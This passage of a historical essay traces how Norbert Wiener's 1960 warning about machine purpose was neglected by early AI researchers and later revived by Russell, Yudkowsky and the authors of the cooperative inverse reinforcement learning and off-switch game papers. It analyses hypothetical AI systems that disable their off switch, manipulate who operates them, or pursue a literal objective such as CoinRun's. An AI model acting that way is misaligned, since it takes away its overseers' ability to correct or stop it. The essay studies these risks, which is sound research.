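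The split between AI and cybernetics probably did its greatest damage later. *On AI vs/as cybernetics*, a short note on a personal website, points out that Wiener's approach, rooted in statistics and control theory, has come to dominate the field McCarthy named. Researchers who turned from logic to learning from feedback were taking up a subject on which Wiener had written warnings, but they learned it from textbooks in a field that had not kept those warnings, so they had little reason to look for them. This is an inference, but it would explain why the silence continued after the methods had changed.

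### Wiener's politics and quarrels

Wiener refused to do military work, which put him at odds with the source of much of AI's money. In a letter titled "A Scientist Rebels", published in *The Atlantic Monthly* in January 1947, he explained that he did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people. McCarthy attributed AI researchers' "good fortune" to the Defense Department's research agency, which had new money to spend, and to one of its officials, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider. He kept defending military funding when students and some faculty at Stanford turned against it in the late 1960s.

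The sources don't show anyone who lived on defence money rejecting Wiener's warnings for that reason. Hong reports that the Navy and the Air Force sponsored symposiums on self-organising systems, one of the main subjects of cybernetics, so military funding did not separate people who liked Wiener's ideas from people who didn't.

Wiener's manner is easier to document. *Time* reported around 1950 that many of his colleagues admitted he was a great mathematician but accused him of sensationalism. *What's in a name?* (2024) calls him extremely possessive about his ideas and describes his clash with Claude Shannon, a co-organiser of the Dartmouth project, over credit for information theory. Conway and Siegelman's biography, *Dark Hero of the Information Age* (2015), recounts his sudden break with McCulloch in the early 1950s, which cut him off from his closest allies among researchers who studied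 the brain as a computing machine. McCarthy's wish not to have to argue with him suggests that this reputation had consequences.

Wiener's public standing counts against this explanation. The American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him a platform for his warnings, and he received the National Medal of Science at the White House shortly before his death. A government that had shunned him for refusing weapons work would not have given him that medal. The record supports only a narrower version of the explanation, that a few people who were very important to AI found him difficult and kept away.

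### Whether Samuel's answer seemed enough

For about twenty-five years after the exchange, the best-known AI programs followed instructions that people had written out. Later examples included expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a list of rules. Burck wrote in *Fortune* that a computer must be told how to do a thing as well as what to do, with rules "in minute and comprehensive detail". Samuel's account of where a program's intentions come from looks like common sense for programs of this kind. Burck presented Samuel's view at length as the sober middle position and never mentioned Wiener, although his article opens with the sorcerer's apprentice.

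This shows that Samuel persuaded one journalist, but not that researchers stopped thinking about Wiener because of Samuel's reply, and none of those quoted here says so. Learning machines also never went away. Hong lists several from around 1960, including the Raytheon Company's "Cybertrons", which could solve problems for which nobody knew a formula, and Frank Rosenblatt's Perceptron, which its promoters advertised as the first machine capable of original ideas.

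A stronger reason for doubt is that programs made of written rules fit Wiener's account of literal-mindedness as well as Samuel's account of intentions. The psychologist Ulric Neisser saw this at the time. He told Burck that people expect a human decision maker to do the right thing even in unexpected circumstances, whereas a computer can deal only with the situations its programmer anticipated. A researcher who thought about expert systems in this way would have found Wiener more relevant. So if Samuel's answer did seem sufficient, it was because researchers took the question to be whether machines have wills of their own, though this is conjecture.

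### Slow progress

In 1964 Burck gave the clearest contemporary reason for setting such warnings aside. He was responding to an article in *Science* by David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, who feared that people would hand decisions to computers to escape responsibility, and that military computers would act before the people nominally in charge could decide anything. They advised against relying on such systems "until we can determine more perfectly what we want from the machines". Burck granted that they had a valid point but called their case one-sided because it was based on "supposition and extrapolation" rather than experience. He added that a company that left its judgement to a machine would lose out to smarter competitors.

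Competition is a good safeguard against the bottle factory, because the owner bears the loss and his rivals can learn from it. That safeguard fails with the war machine, because everyone suffers the loss at once. Still, Burck was right that nobody had yet seen a learning machine do serious harm.

By the 1970s the public doubted that AI worked at all. According to McCarthy's *Review of “Artificial Intelligence”*, the physicist James Lighthill surveyed the field in 1973 for the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science. His unfavourable report began one of the dry periods in British AI funding. In a BBC debate McCarthy asked Lighthill why AI researchers should give up after 20 years when physicists had not mastered turbulence in 100. Researchers who had to argue that AI was possible had little occasion to discuss whether it might be dangerous.

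Slow progress can't explain the neglect in the first ten years, however, because the leading researchers expected progress to be fast. In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion and would discover an important new mathematical theorem, and he still stood by the forecast in 1964. Minsky expected machines to be smarter than people in many ways within thirty years, and thought that "if we work hard" people might hold a reasonable conversation with a machine within five years. Simon and Minsky therefore had more reason than most to worry about what such machines would be asked to do. Yet neither took up Wiener's question, so something else must explain why.

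### No problem to work on

A seventh explanation is that Wiener gave researchers nothing they could try to solve. His 1960 essay contains no theorem, no experiment and no method for making sure that the purpose put into a machine is the one we want. Bynum, who admires him, complains that Wiener's discussions are "casual and incomplete in exactly the places" where readers want him to be rigorous.

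McCarthy's review shows how badly Wiener's warning suited the new field. McCarthy asked critics of AI to name the easiest task they thought a computer could not do, so that researchers could attempt it, and he said that anyone who wanted to show that something was impossible had to prove theorems. Wiener's warning met neither standard, because he was not claiming that machines would fail at a task and had no proof that people would choose one badly. A researcher could agree with the whole essay and still have nothing to do differently.

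This is also an inference, and there is an argument against it. Samuel's paper, if not Wiener's essay, contained the material for a technical problem. Samuel knew that a useless scoring function could satisfy his learning rule perfectly, and he could have asked how a designer might tell, in general, whether a machine that meets its test has learned what the test was meant to check. Instead he went on improving how well the program played checkers.

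## How AI risk writers took up Wiener

Computer scientists eventually turned Wiener's warning into a technical problem, but most people who worry about AI risk seem to have come to the problem before they came to Wiener. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past alarms over new technology, writes that his concerns "have no doubt influenced" those of his successors today, but the dates make this doubtful for the years before 2013.

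### The same fable without Wiener

Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007) does not mention Wiener, but it takes the fable further than he did. A man asks a device called the Outcome Pump to get his mother out of a burning building, and it does so by blowing the building up. When he forbids explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. Each repair to the wish rules out one bad outcome and leaves the others, and Yudkowsky concludes that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality". Wiener told people to be quite sure of the purpose they put into a machine. If Yudkowsky is right, nobody can become sure by adding clauses, and the only safe genie is one that already shares the wisher's values.

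Yudkowsky may still have known of Wiener in 2007. The shared fable is weak evidence either way, because such stories are very common. Schneier on Security's *AIs as Modern Genies* places them in every culture and gives the example of Tithonus, who received immortality without youth and withered but could not die.

Better evidence comes from five years later. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of early ideas about AI as a catastrophic risk, with the help of research assistants. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the organisation that became MIRI, so he was well placed to know whom its members had read. The timeline has entries for Samuel Butler, Turing, von Neumann and Good, but none for Wiener. Muehlhauser cites Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) for the idea that a machine's goals may be too simple to capture what people value. Its robots have orders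 to guard men from harm, so they interfere with every part of human life and lobotomise anyone who resists. He calls this "perverse instantiation", a term he took from a book that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom was still writing.

Wiener appears only in a comment below the timeline, where Muehlhauser quotes a 1974 article by Versenyi on Wiener's "slave paradox", the conflict between wanting a machine to be intelligent and wanting it to be subservient. Versenyi thought that people could make such a robot perfectly safe only if they knew exactly what all their purposes were in every possible situation. Yudkowsky reached nearly the same conclusion 33 years later. One reader, Wei Dai, doubted that the timeline had been worth the trouble. Muehlhauser answered that history can show how often people arrive at an idea independently, and the fable of the literal wish looks like an example.

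A LessWrong post discussed the 1960 essay on 21 July 2013. Its author was working on a MIRI project about whether anyone can know in advance what to do about AI, and Wiener was a good test case. The post quoted the famous sentence, including its condition, and the passages on the war game and the slave. It appeared two months after the *New York Times* printed Wiener's lost 1949 essay, though there is no evidence that one led to the other. Readers gave the post 30 points, a modest score on a site where popular posts receive hundreds.

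### Russell and the variables nobody mentioned

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, did the most to make the sentence famous. In November 2014 he took part in a debate on the website Edge, whose editor cited Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as one reason people were discussing the subject again. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, gave a mathematical reason for taking the old stories seriously. If a system sets *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those variables.

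Suppose a program divides $100 between the speed of a delivery service (*x*) and its safety (*y*). If its score counts only speed, it sets *x* = 100 and *y* = 0. Nothing in the score penalizes safety, but spending on safety doesn't raise the score. If the score were *x* × *y* instead, the program would spend $50 on each. The designer's mistake is leaving something out, as the father did in his wish in "The Monkey's Paw".

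Russell compared this with the stories of the genie, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. He did not mention Wiener in that passage, but a June 2016 paper he wrote with colleagues opens by quoting Wiener.

### A machine that does not know the goal

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues open *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) with Wiener's sentence, which they call one of the earliest explanations of what goes wrong when a powerful machine has an incorrect objective. They propose that, instead of being given a finished purpose, the machine should know that it is meant to serve a person, start out uncertain what that person wants, and learn it.

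"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" starts from an older method, inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and infers the goal that would explain the behaviour. The method has two flaws. A machine that watches people make coffee every morning may adopt getting coffee as its own goal, which is easy to fix by giving it the permanent objective of serving the person. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes that the person acts as efficiently as she would alone, but someone who wants to teach will explain the steps, show where the spare coffee is, and let the learner practise even if the first few cups are undrinkable.

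"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes a game between a human, H, and a robot, R. At every step both receive the same reward, but only H knows θ (theta), the quantity that determines it. R starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and revises these probabilities as it watches what H does. Because they share the reward, H has a reason to teach R about θ and R has a reason to learn, without anyone programming them to.

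In one of their examples, H and R make office supplies. H values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then R makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples, and R at first thinks every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. If she ignores R, she makes two staples. R concludes that θ is below 0.5, takes the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, R concludes that she values them about equally.

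| H makes | Worth to her | R then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gets 4.1 more from the robot by giving up 0.02 of her own output. The best action when a learner is watching is therefore different from the best action when she is alone.

The game is a fairly direct answer to Wiener's remark about two foreign agencies that communicate incompletely about a common purpose. It gives the players a common purpose by definition and makes communication part of the play. Samuel would not have objected to the design either, because the programmers set one intention, to serve H, and the machine derives its other aims by rules they wrote.

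Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also contrast the problem with its counterpart in economics, where an employer sets incentives for an employee. Employees have desires of their own, but in AI, they write, misalignment comes entirely from missing information, because if people could write down the correct reward function, they could program it in. This account leaves out Wiener's clever slave, who understood his master perfectly well, and the CoinRun agent, whose reward was correct. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) treats such failures as a separate part of the alignment problem.

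The game shows how a robot would behave if its objective were to serve H, but not how engineers could train a system to have that objective. A claim that a training method produces it would need a separate argument, and Wiener's sentence doesn't help, because he wrote about stating a purpose rather than training a system to have one.

### The off-switch game

In his 1960 essay, Wiener feared that people would not know when to turn a machine off. In 1970 Good worried that a very intelligent machine could protect itself from being switched off by recommending older men as its operators, because they would not be worried about losing their jobs. Muehlhauser includes this worry in his timeline. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues ask when a machine would have a reason to avoid being switched off.

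A machine can have a reason to stop people from switching it off even if it doesn't fear death, because it can't achieve its objective while it is off. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". "The Off-Switch Game" examines what kind of machine would not disable its off switch.

R is considering an action. It can act at once and disable the switch, switch itself off, or tell H what it plans and wait. If R waits, H either lets it go ahead or switches it off. R wants whatever is best for H but does not know whether the action is good for her. Suppose it believes the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

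| What R does | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks, and H judges correctly | +10 | 0 | +6 |

R does best by asking, because it expects H to stop it only if the action would hurt her, and in that case being stopped serves R's objective too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general for a human who always judges correctly. The advantage of asking over the next best choice is the smaller of the average good the action might do (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) and the average harm (0.4 × 20 = 8). This is positive whenever R assigns some probability to both good and bad outcomes. If R is certain about the action, the advantage is zero, and R gains nothing by leaving the switch working.

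The result depends on H's judging correctly, and the paper admits that people often don't. Its example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler a big red off switch. To see how much this matters, suppose that H judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the action is good or bad. Asking is then worth

0.6 × *q* × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − *q*) × 20 = 14*q* − 8

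so R should ask only if *q* is above about 0.57. Below that, it does better to switch itself off. (The paper uses a more realistic rule, by which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake.)

Suppose a second robot is much more confident and assigns probability 0.95 to the action being good. Acting at once is then worth 8.5, and asking is worth 10.5*q* − 1.

| How often H judges correctly | Asking, doubtful robot | Asking, confident robot |
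|---|---|---|
| Always | 6 | 9.5 |
| 9 times in 10 | 4.6 | 8.45 |
| 7 times in 10 | 1.8 | 6.35 |
| Half the time | −1 | 4.25 |
| Best choice without asking | 0 (switch off) | 8.5 (act at once) |

The confident robot will act without asking a person who is right nine times out of ten. If its confidence is justified, this is the right thing to do for her. But suppose the engineers gave it the wrong starting beliefs, and the true probability that the action is good is 0.6. The robot still acts at once, which has an expected value of −2, when asking would have had an expected value of 4.6. People no longer have to state the purpose correctly, but they have to give the machine the right amount of doubt about it, and the machine must not lose that doubt too soon by learning something false.

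Others have worked on this weak point. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the original assumptions about human error and the robot's beliefs as typically unrealistic, and extends the result to any pattern of error and any beliefs. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies players who cannot see everything. It also cites a critique by Carey, *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, whose title suggests the worry that a robot designed along these lines could still resist correction.

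Given Wiener's concerns, the more serious gap is that the game ignores time pressure. R announces its plan and waits for as long as H needs. Wiener was writing about machines so fast that people "have not the data to intervene" and can judge correctly only by luck. In the game, their ignorance lowers *q*. Waiting may also reduce the payoff. If a delay takes 5 points from the doubtful robot's owner, asking a person who is right nine times in ten is worth −0.4, and the robot should switch itself off. Its designers can only shorten the delay or supply better information, the two remedies that follow from Wiener's examples.

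Still, the off-switch game connects two dangers that Wiener presented separately, the literal-minded machine and the clever slave. He never explained how a machine without wishes could come to defy anyone. In the game, defiance follows from literal-mindedness, because a robot that is certain of its objective and works for a fallible person has a reason to disable the switch, even if it serves that objective faithfully.

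Russell presented the approach to general readers in *Human Compatible* (2019). In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, he explains its first principle, that a machine's only purpose is to realise human preferences. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's third law tells robots to protect their own existence. Russell thinks the first principle makes this law unnecessary, since people want the machine to survive only because it is useful to them.

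### The Wiener people quote

Russell and his colleagues quote Wiener's sentence in a shortened, slightly altered form. Wiener wrote that we "cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it". Their paper has "cannot interfere effectively", followed by an ellipsis in place of his reason, that the action is too fast and irrevocable for people to get the information in time. Readers still learn that the warning is about machines nobody can stop, but not why. In a talk to a general audience, Russell also left out the condition that the machine cannot be stopped, and began at "we had better be quite sure". With each cut, the warning seems to be more about the machine's purpose alone.

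AI risk writers now use Midas as their example in place of Wiener's war game. This is a loss, because Midas is greedy and his story suggests that the cure is to want less. An engineer who has to choose a reward is much more like the designers of the war machine.

AI risk writers also quote the sentence without Wiener's politics, both his fear of what owners would do with obedient machines and his attack on gadget worshipers. Neither the cooperative game nor the off-switch game can represent these concerns, because each has a single human whose wishes define success. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of several people with competing aims to later work. If that single human were the owner of Wiener's automatic factory, a robot that learned his preferences perfectly would still put the workers out of their jobs.

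Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and one of the critics Russell was debating in 2014, is closer to this side of Wiener. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argues that the belief in autonomous machines hides the people behind them. His example is automatic translation, which depends on millions of human translators. Companies collect their work every day without paying for it and present the result as the machine's own. He compares this with building pyramids "in the service of this deity" when the work really serves an elite.

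Lanier also thinks that AI risk writers focus on the wrong part of the problem. He argues that if someone can print cheap drones that kill people, it makes little difference whether teenagers, terrorists or an algorithm direct them, so society has to control the drones. Like Wiener's failsafe devices, such controls work best against dangers that people already understand. Part of Lanier's case was that no algorithm of 2014 was good enough to run the drones, and that part has held up least well.

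In 2019 John Brockman, the editor of Edge, published *Possible Minds*, a collection of essays that took Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as their starting point. Russell called his essay "The Purpose Put into the Machine". The psychologist Steven Pinker drew a different lesson from Wiener. He applauded Wiener's belief in the strength of ideas and quoted his remark that the danger lies in "what man makes of" the machine. Pinker thinks stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. In his view, evolution gave some male primates a drive to dominate, but an intelligent system need not have one.

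This is a fair objection to the Greek slave and to Butler's prediction that machines would take over, but like Samuel's reply, it doesn't address the bottle factory example. Pinker and Russell could both quote Wiener accurately because he wrote the reassurance in the 1950s and the warning in 1960.

Other readers have gone back to Wiener for his science. Lloyd (2019), in *Norbert Wiener’s Human Use of Human Beings is more relevant than ever*, traces today's neural networks to Wiener's work on the brain and on perception by computers, but thinks he was wrong to extend cybernetics to human beings. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) argues that the AI of the past decade has come closer to the aims of Wiener's cybernetics in the 1940s than to those of the 1956 Dartmouth project, though it calls some of his views incomplete or inaccurate.

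By 2020, when Brian Christian published *The Alignment Problem*, a book for general readers, the worry had a settled name that Wiener never used. Writers can now state the warning without quoting anybody, and it has spread further than Wiener's name, largely in the form that Russell gave it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI may follow the objectives people gave it rather than those they meant, even if it recognises what they want. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells the story of Midas, adds Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, and cites Russell's 2019 work for the alignment problem.

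### Did his prophecies fail?

Pessimists Archive ends its article by saying that Wiener's prophecies "didn't come true", and adds ironically that this time, like last time, it is different. People who quote Wiener as a prophet should address the predictions he got wrong. But the article groups together his warnings about jobs, weapons, wishes and rebellious machines, and some of these have held up better than others.

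Wiener's forecast about jobs has held up worst. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a companion to the LessWrong post of July 2013, compares his prediction of a depression worse than that of the 1930s with the American record. More than a million factory workers lost their jobs to automation in the first wave, which began in the 1960s. But the unemployment rate was about 6% when Wiener was writing and about 7% in later decades, compared with 20% in the Depression. The post calls his predictions naive in hindsight and criticizes him for relying on one argument that seemed strong without asking why economists disagreed.

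Yudkowsky gave the economists' argument. If a hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, then 30 units of labour make 10 hot dogs in 10 buns. If a machine cuts the labour for a hot dog to 1 unit, some people move to making buns, and the same 30 units make 15 of each. Everyone keeps working and there is more to eat.

Some readers objected that Wiener's prediction was conditional. He expected the average person to have nothing left to sell only once the second industrial revolution, which would devalue the brain, was "accomplished", and in 2013 it had not been. The hot dog example assumes that people can move to work that machines don't do more cheaply. If a machine could also make the buns for less than a person needs to live on, people would have no such work to move to.

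Another reader pointed out that the unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. The share of American men with a job or looking for one had fallen from 87.5% in 1950 to about 70%. The post's author replied that more men were studying, more were living past 65, and more of their wives were working, so automation need not be the cause.

Under the conditional reading, Wiener's reasoning holds up but his timing does not, since in 1954 he gave the new machines at most twenty years. According to the post, he must have expected trouble soon, or he would not have gone to the unions. A reader answered that Wiener had contacted only two or three officials. A commenter on the Pessimists Archive article defends the larger warnings in a similar way, saying that Wiener's generation underestimated how hard it would be to build a machine as intelligent as a person, and that people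 are now close to doing so. This is possible, but it would still mean that Wiener was wrong about how long it would take.

Wiener's sentence about purpose, by contrast, is advice about what people had better do if they use a machine they cannot interrupt. Such advice does not fail because a catastrophe has not yet happened. A critic may fairly answer that a warning without a date is easy to give because it can never be wrong. But Wiener's advice would be too cautious if people often ran fast machines that they couldn't stop in time, with badly chosen purposes, and seldom came to harm. Knight Capital did come to harm, though from a forgotten program rather than a badly chosen purpose.
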